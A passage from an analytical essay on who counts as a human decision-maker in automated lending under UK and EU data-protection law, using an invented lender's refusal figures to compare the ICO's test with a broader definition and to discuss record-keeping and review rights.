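A bank could run a similar check on its analysts. Suppose the software refuses 1,000 men and 1,000 women with the same scores, and the analysts approve 200 of the men and 80 of the women anyway. The gap is suspicious, but the men may have had better explanations in their files. If 12% of the approved men later default and only 4% of the approved women do, the analysts probably held women to a higher standard. Even this isn't conclusive, because a few women with exceptionally strong files could lower the women's average default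 rate.

Fairness is therefore a serious argument for removing human discretion. Khoei cites research in which automation reduced discrimination in credit decisions, and software that never receives an applicant's name can't react to it. But the generic system in the European experiment had learned from real data to favour men, and the people overseeing it did not stop it. A lender that automates its decisions replaces its employees' prejudices with whatever prejudices its data contain, but it can test software on 10,000 files in an afternoon, which it can't do with an analyst.

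### Bad decisions by people who really decided

The people in these studies were the decision-makers even when their results were poor. The machine would have earned the car lender more money, but the lender's underwriters chose which loans to make and at what price, without instructions from software. An analyst with full authority over yellow cases is also the decision-maker when she uses it to turn down people from a district she dislikes. An applicant she refuses needs anti-discrimination law, because a court that asked only whether a person had been involved would have to find that one had.

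Very poor decisions can still count against a lender, because regulators expect the person making them to be competent. But the standard can't require that person to outperform the software. Otherwise, the underwriters would have stopped being decision-makers in 2013, when their employer introduced a better system elsewhere in the company, even though nothing about their own work had changed.

Good loan performance proves little about who decided. If a bank's software is excellent, an adviser who follows its every green or red light without reading the file will have a low default rate. An auditor who looked only at loan performance would be impressed, even though the adviser contributed nothing to it.

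## Judging each person in one lending process

A fictional British lender illustrates how the two criteria apply across a whole process. It makes personal loans online and in branches, using a traffic-light system. Online applicants with a green or red light get their answer within seconds. In a branch, an adviser sees the light first and can take an unusual case out of the standard process. Risk analysts decide every yellow case from either channel.

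### Ten thousand applications

In one year, the lender receives 10,000 applications. Its software marks 6,000 green, 2,500 red and 1,500 yellow. Advisers refuse 60 of the green applications and approve 25 of the red ones. Analysts approve 900 of the yellow applications and refuse the other 600.

| Light | Applications | Approved | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 6,000 | 5,940 | 60 |
| Red | 2,500 | 25 | 2,475 |
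| Yellow | 1,500 | 900 | 600 |
| Total | 10,000 | 6,865 | 3,135 |

If the lender advertised that "our analysts decide", this would be true of the yellow cases but would mislead most of the people it refuses. Analysts made only 600 of the 3,135 refusals (about 19%), while 2,475 (about 79%) simply followed a red light.

Some of those 2,475 applicants may still have had a human decision, because an adviser can consider a red case and let the refusal stand. Suppose 1,500 of the red applications came in online and 1,000 in branches. The branch records show that advisers properly considered 300 of the 1,000, approved 25 and left 275 refused. They read out the other 700 refusals without looking into them.

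| How the applicant came to be refused | Refusals | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Red light online, instant answer | 1,500 | 48% |
| Red light in a branch, adviser only read it out | 700 | 22% |
| Red light in a branch, adviser considered the case and agreed | 275 | 9% |
| Yellow light, analyst refused | 600 | 19% |
| Green light, adviser refused | 60 | 2% |

On these figures, people decided 935 refusals (about 30%) and software decided 2,200. The lender could not have worked this out from the lights and outcomes alone, because the 275 and the 700 look the same in its totals.

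### Eight people and two tests

The broad definition, from Züger and colleagues, counts anyone with a significant impact on the quality of decisions at any stage. The UK test is whether there was meaningful human involvement in taking the particular decision. The verdicts below follow the ICO's March 2026 draft guidance because the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still listed its guidance on AI and automated decisions as forthcoming on 13 November.

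| Person | Closeness | Influence | Broad definition | UK test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manager who sets the cut-offs | Far; never sees the applicant | Very large, over whole groups | Counts | Does not count |
| Model developer | Far; works on old cases | Large, within the manager's instructions | Counts | Does not count |
| Credit reference agency's staff | Far from the loan, nearer to the score | Large for those who design the score, small for most others | Designers count; others seldom do | Do not count towards the lender's decision |
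| Adviser who only enters data | Near in time, but not considering whether to lend | Can prevent or cause errors | Probably counts | Does not count |
| Adviser who can bypass the software | Near, if she considers the case | Can change the outcome of unusual cases | Counts | Counts only in cases she considers |
| Risk analyst | Near; considers the applicant and the loan | Can approve or refuse | Counts | Counts, if she properly examines the file |
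| Later reviewer | Near to the new decision, too late for the old one | Can reverse the refusal | Counts | Does not count for the original refusal |
| Applicant using the online form | Near the start of her own case | Can change the result through what she enters | May count | Does not count |

The manager probably affects more applicants than anybody else in the table. Suppose she moves the 500 strongest red applications into the yellow range, and the analysts approve a fifth of them. That produces 100 more loans, four times as many as the advisers secured for red applicants all year. She still took no part in deciding any of those cases. She could count as their decision-maker on the grounds that the software merely applies her rule, but only if the rule were very simple.

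Under the broad definition, whether the developer counts as a human decision-maker depends on how much she decides about the system. Züger and colleagues list data selection, input screen design and error handling among the technical factors that affect a system's recommendations. A developer who makes these choices has a significant impact, but one who only moves the finished software to a new server does not.

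Work on the score at the credit reference agency does not count as human involvement under the UK test, because nobody there considers whether this lender should make this loan. In the EU, the score may be a separate automated decision if it plays a determining role in the lender's decision. A British court may take the EU ruling on this point into account but does not have to follow it. Either way, the lender should know what the agency contributed, because the ICO wants applicants to learn whether another organisation's data influenced an automated decision about them.

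The two advisers in the table may be the same person handling different applications. She enters the first and tells the applicant that the system has returned a red light. On the second, she notices that the applicant's income has stopped only until a pension begins, so she handles the loan manually. Under the UK test, she counts as a decision-maker only for the second application. A lender therefore can't identify its decision-makers by listing the job titles of everyone "in the loop".

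The analyst is the easiest person to classify, but even she does not automatically count as a decision-maker. A yellow file may contain little besides a credit score and other profiling. The ICO warns that profiling is often complex, which makes its results hard for a reviewer to explain or challenge. An analyst who phones the applicant and reads bank statements has other evidence to weigh against the score, while one who refuses the application after looking only at the score may have added nothing to it.

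Including the applicant makes some sense under the broad definition, because her mistakes can lower the quality of the decision. But it would be unfair to hold her responsible for the result. HIIG recommends that lenders keep forms simple and offer personal contact, so that applicants don't need special skills and aren't blamed for lacking them. If hundreds of self-employed applicants enter turnover instead of profit, the lender should fix the form.

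The broad definition therefore includes almost everyone in the table, while the UK test includes only the analyst and the adviser who uses her power to intervene. The two approaches are closer than this suggests, because Züger and colleagues found that advisers and analysts were the people most clearly acting as humans in the loop. Their wider list can help explain why the lender refuses 3,135 people, but it doesn't help a refused applicant prove that software decided her case.

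### Other loans and another branch

A customer at an online shop applies to pay for £90 shoes in three instalments. The software answers within seconds and refuses doubtful cases instead of referring them to a person. With no adviser or analyst involved, the customer is the only person who handles the application before the answer. Her part in filling in the form therefore matters more under the broad definition, but it still doesn't count under the UK test.

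It is uncertain whether the decision is significant enough for the safeguards to apply. The ICO sets no minimum amount for credit refusals and accepts that a decision with little impact on most people can seriously affect someone at risk. For example, a refusal matters more to a parent who has no other way to buy school shoes before Monday than to a customer who can pay by card.

Suppose a bank's mortgage software gives only a provisional yes, and an analyst checks every application before the bank makes an offer. The analyst then counts as a human decision-maker for the green cases too, as long as she really examines them. If the software still rejects red applications before she sees them, nothing changes for those applicants.

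A mortgage also involves a surveyor, who values the house. If she values it at £240,000 instead of £260,000, the bank may refuse the loan or lend less. She uses judgement about this property, so she clearly counts under the broad definition. Under the UK test, she resembles the adviser who grades an applicant's reliability. If software uses her figure to make the rest of the decision, she has supplied an important input but hasn't decided whether to lend.

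For an applicant in the EU, whether the analyst counts as a human decision-maker matters more with a mortgage than with a car loan. The new Consumer Credit Directive lets borrowers demand a review even if a person made the decision, but it doesn't cover loans secured by a mortgage. A mortgage applicant whom an analyst refused because of a low score can't use that right, and Article 22 of the GDPR may not help her either.

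**A loan above one million euros.** Banks involve more people in loans this large. Suppose an analyst examines the application and writes a memo, and three directors make the final decision. The analyst is no longer the last person to judge the case, but she may still influence the decision more than any of the directors.

If the directors sign without reading the memo, nobody meets all of the ICO's criteria alone, because the directors have the authority to decide but only the analyst, who lacks it, has considered the case. It would still be odd to call the decision solely automated, since the directors deferred to a person's judgement and the software didn't determine the outcome. The answer would be different if the memo only repeated the software's recommendation.

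Suppose half of the invented lender's 1,000 red branch applications came from branches that deduct £50 from an adviser's bonus each time she overrides a red result and approves the case. Advisers there approved three of their 500 red cases, while advisers in the branches with no deduction approved 22 of 500. If the applicants were similar, the gap is very unlikely to be due to chance.

Every adviser has the same written authority, but those in the first group are much less free to use it. Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019) reports the regulator's earlier advice that reviewers should feel confident they will not be penalised for overriding the system. The current draft omits this point, but a court could still consider it. If 130 of the 275 considered refusals came from the branches with the penalty, the lender would have a strong claim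 to human involvement in only the other 145.

### Should the criteria be fixed?

These verdicts changed even where job titles and written powers stayed the same, which supports Züger and colleagues' claim that significance depends on the process. This doesn't settle whether the law should also work this way, because a rule that fits each case well may be hard to follow in advance.

Lenders have good reason to want predictable rules, because getting the classification wrong can be expensive, especially in the EU, where a company may need an exception before it automates a decision. The European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* reports that the Dutch regulator fined Uber for automatically deactivating drivers' accounts over suspected fraud or low customer ratings, and for failing to inform drivers properly. Complaints from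 171 French drivers prompted the investigation, which covered incidents between 2018 and 2022. Uber has appealed.

Case-by-case judgement can also look unequal. Two applicants with the same income and score get red lights in different branches. The first applicant's adviser considers her case and agrees with the refusal, while the second applicant's adviser reads the refusal from the screen. Only the second applicant gets the safeguards for automated decisions. The difference is justified because only the first applicant's case was considered by a person, but neither refusal letter shows this.

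Fixed criteria are also quicker to audit. An auditor can check in an afternoon whether 40 analysts hold written authority and a training certificate. To find out whether the analysts used that authority, the auditor would have to read files, compare notes with outcomes and perhaps interview staff.

A lender can meet most fixed criteria without changing how it decides. Suppose a regulator required an employee to open at least two documents and spend ten minutes on each file. An adviser could meet the requirement by opening two documents and waiting ten minutes without reading them, while an experienced analyst who correctly settled a simple case in four minutes would fail.

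Official statistics show how little a system's label can reveal. According to the ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), a draft impact assessment, only 1% of UK businesses handling digital personal data reported using automated decision-making in 2024. The ICO notes that many organisations call their systems "decision support" and infers that solely automated decisions are rare because many of these systems keep people involved.

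The ICO's finding that most employers wrongly regarded their hiring software as decision support casts doubt on that inference. DLA Piper's *UK ICO report on automated decision making in recruitment* (2026) explains that these employers failed, as a result, to provide safeguards such as transparency and monitoring for bias. The 1% is therefore better evidence of what businesses call their systems than of how those systems work. The same caution applies to another figure in the impact assessment, that 84% of organisations using AI say they check its output.

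Fixed criteria work much better for ruling people out as decision-makers than for ruling them in. A rule that excludes anyone without authority to change the result is easy to apply, and a lender can't use it to prove that other employees count. The ICO's draft already contains several such exclusions, for system design, data entry and occasional spot checks. If none of them applies to a person, somebody still has to look at what she did in the case.

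British ministers could make regulations under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* in the same way. They might say that a refusal has no human involvement if no employee opened the file before the lender sent the refusal. A rule that any refusal signed by a trained analyst has human involvement would be riskier, because it would give lenders a reason to collect signatures.

The lender should also have to prove the human involvement it relies on. Otherwise, flexible criteria favour the lender, because it holds the files. HIIG proposes reversing the burden of proof for discrimination in consumer credit, partly to encourage banks to design fairer processes. The same reasoning applies here, and a lender that already kept good records would have little extra work to do.

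### A threshold or a matter of degree

The UK test divides applicants into only two groups, even when it is applied perfectly. At the invented lender, 2,200 refused applicants get the safeguards of Article 22C and 935 do not. One of the 935 might be a man whom an analyst refused after 20 minutes, almost entirely because of a credit score that reflected someone else's default.

EPIC (2026) criticised the ICO's draft for covering only significant decisions made without meaningful human involvement. EPIC fears a "massive loophole" in which a person presses a button while software makes every meaningful decision. It adds that contesting a decision takes time people may not have, and that some losses cannot be undone, such as a job that has gone to someone else.

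EPIC's example is weaker than its general complaint. Under the ICO's draft, human involvement must be active and more than a token gesture, so the rules would still cover a decision where an employee only presses the button. The loophole is that an applicant can't see whether the employee read the file first, and so can't prove that the involvement was a token gesture. But EPIC's complaint about scope is still right about the man with somebody else's default, who lacks the safeguards because his analyst really was involved.

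The man can't insist on a fresh decision under Article 22C, but he can still ask for his data and have the false default corrected. LOTI's *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report on human review produced with the law firm Shoosmiths, points out that decisions outside Article 22 are often still subject to duties of transparency and human review under wider data protection law or public sector rules.

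In *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs*, Huq (2026) sees the same gap in decisions by public authorities. He notes that the safeguards do not cover decisions with meaningful human involvement, even where AI materially influences them. He would fill the gap with the *Tameside* duty, which requires officials under English public law to take reasonable steps to inform themselves before they decide.

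The duty comes from a 1970s dispute about grammar schools. A minister ordered a council to carry out a school reform because he doubted that it could select pupils in time without the teachers' cooperation. The House of Lords held that he had not informed himself adequately, since he had not established whether the council could make a reasonable selection without them. Huq argues that an official who relies on AI should similarly inquire into the system's suitability and reliability, as well as the facts of the case. How much inquiry the law requires would depend on the statutory context and on how, and how much, the official relies on the system.

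The *Tameside* duty does not bind a private lender, but a lender could adopt it voluntarily. An analyst who uses a score only to decide which bank statements to read first needs to know little about it. An analyst who refuses nearly everyone with a low score should know how often the score is wrong for applicants like the one she is assessing. Even where the duty binds public bodies, it gives limited protection because, as Huq explains, courts intervene only if no reasonable authority could have thought its inquiries sufficient.

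Lending already involves many degrees of automation. The ICO cites a 2024 Bank of England survey in which 75% of UK financial firms reported using AI, and 55% of their AI applications involved automated decision-making. Only 2% of those automated uses were fully autonomous, so the survey must have counted software that people could still overrule. A yes-or-no test treats all the uses in between as either automated or human.

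In its impact assessment, the ICO considered more detailed guidance on the stages of automation, which would have specified degrees of human involvement and which of them were meaningful. It rated this option highly for public confidence and risk management but poorly for practicality, and chose a simpler update. The poor rating is weak evidence against describing degrees, because the same option included a costly review of technical and organisational measures. The option would also have kept the threshold for meaningful involvement and only described the degrees leading up to it in more detail.

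Making rights depend on the degree of involvement would go further. Suppose the law gave the right to a review to everyone whose refusal rested mainly on a score or an automated recommendation. If analysts' notes name the score as the main reason for 350 of their 600 refusals, 2,550 people could ask for a review instead of 2,200. But people could then argue about whether a refusal rested mainly on the score, and analysts might start writing "overall affordability" where they used to write "low score".

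The EU's Consumer Credit Directive avoids that problem by giving the right whenever automated processing is part of the assessment. At the invented lender, this would cover all 3,135 refused applicants. If 4% of them asked for a review, the lender would handle about 125 requests a year instead of 88. The extra 37 would take one employee about a week, at an hour each.

A threshold still makes sense for deciding whether a lender needs special permission to automate, since the lender must know whether it is automating. But it is a poor way to decide who gets an explanation or a second look, because the man with somebody else's default on his record needs both as much as an applicant whom software refused.

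### The records behind each verdict

The ICO recommends keeping a record of each person's part in a decision and an audit trail for automated decisions. The audit trail should show the key decision points and the factors the system used at each one. If the system evaluated alternatives, the lender should understand why it did not select them.

| Person | Records the lender needs |
|---|---|
| Manager | Every version of the cut-offs, with the date, the reason and who approved it |
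| Developer | Model version, data used, test results and known weaknesses |
| Credit reference agency's staff | The score supplied, when it arrived, and how the lender used it |
| Adviser who enters data | What she entered, the document it came from and any later correction |
| Adviser who can bypass the software | What she examined, when, what she could have changed and why she did or did not |
| Risk analyst | The same, plus information she obtained herself and the weight she gave the score |
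| Later reviewer | The applicant's request, new evidence, the reviewer's powers and her reasons |
| Applicant | The version of the form, her answers and any changes staff or software made |

Most of the records in the upper half of the table describe how the system treats applicants in general. An auditor can use them to trace an unusual rise in refusals, but approved policies can't show that somebody considered a particular applicant. To show that, the lender needs notes that the adviser or analyst wrote before the lender applied the decision.

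The notes must be specific. Suppose 240 of the 275 notes on considered red cases read "no special circumstances". The advisers may have looked carefully and found nothing, or they may have clicked a standard reply. A note such as "pension starts in ten months, but savings cover only four" is much better evidence because the adviser could hardly have written it without reading the file. If the software drafts the notes, the lender should save the draft and the adviser's changes separately.

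A lender should also look for patterns across files that no single file would show. Data Protection Report says the ICO advised in 2019 that monitoring reports should flag reviewers who routinely agree with the system and can't demonstrate that they genuinely assessed its output. The lender should keep bonus rules and workload figures with these reports, because without them an auditor could see that one group of branches approved three reds and the other 22, but not why.

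Züger and colleagues suggest appointing someone to oversee the entire process and share knowledge with the people involved. In the invented lender, that person would notice that the advertisement about analysts did not match the refusal figures. She would need access to both the agency's and the lender's information, and enough independence to report that most refusals had no human decision-maker.

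For most files, it should be enough to record a short reason for the decision, the documents consulted and the time, with closer checks on a sample. Logging every scroll and pause would put staff under constant surveillance without proving that they understood what they read.

If the record of a refusal is missing, a British lender should treat the decision as solely automated and offer an explanation and a review. This adds little work even if an adviser did consider the case. An EU lender should do the same, but a later review can't make the original refusal lawful if the lender had no right to automate it.
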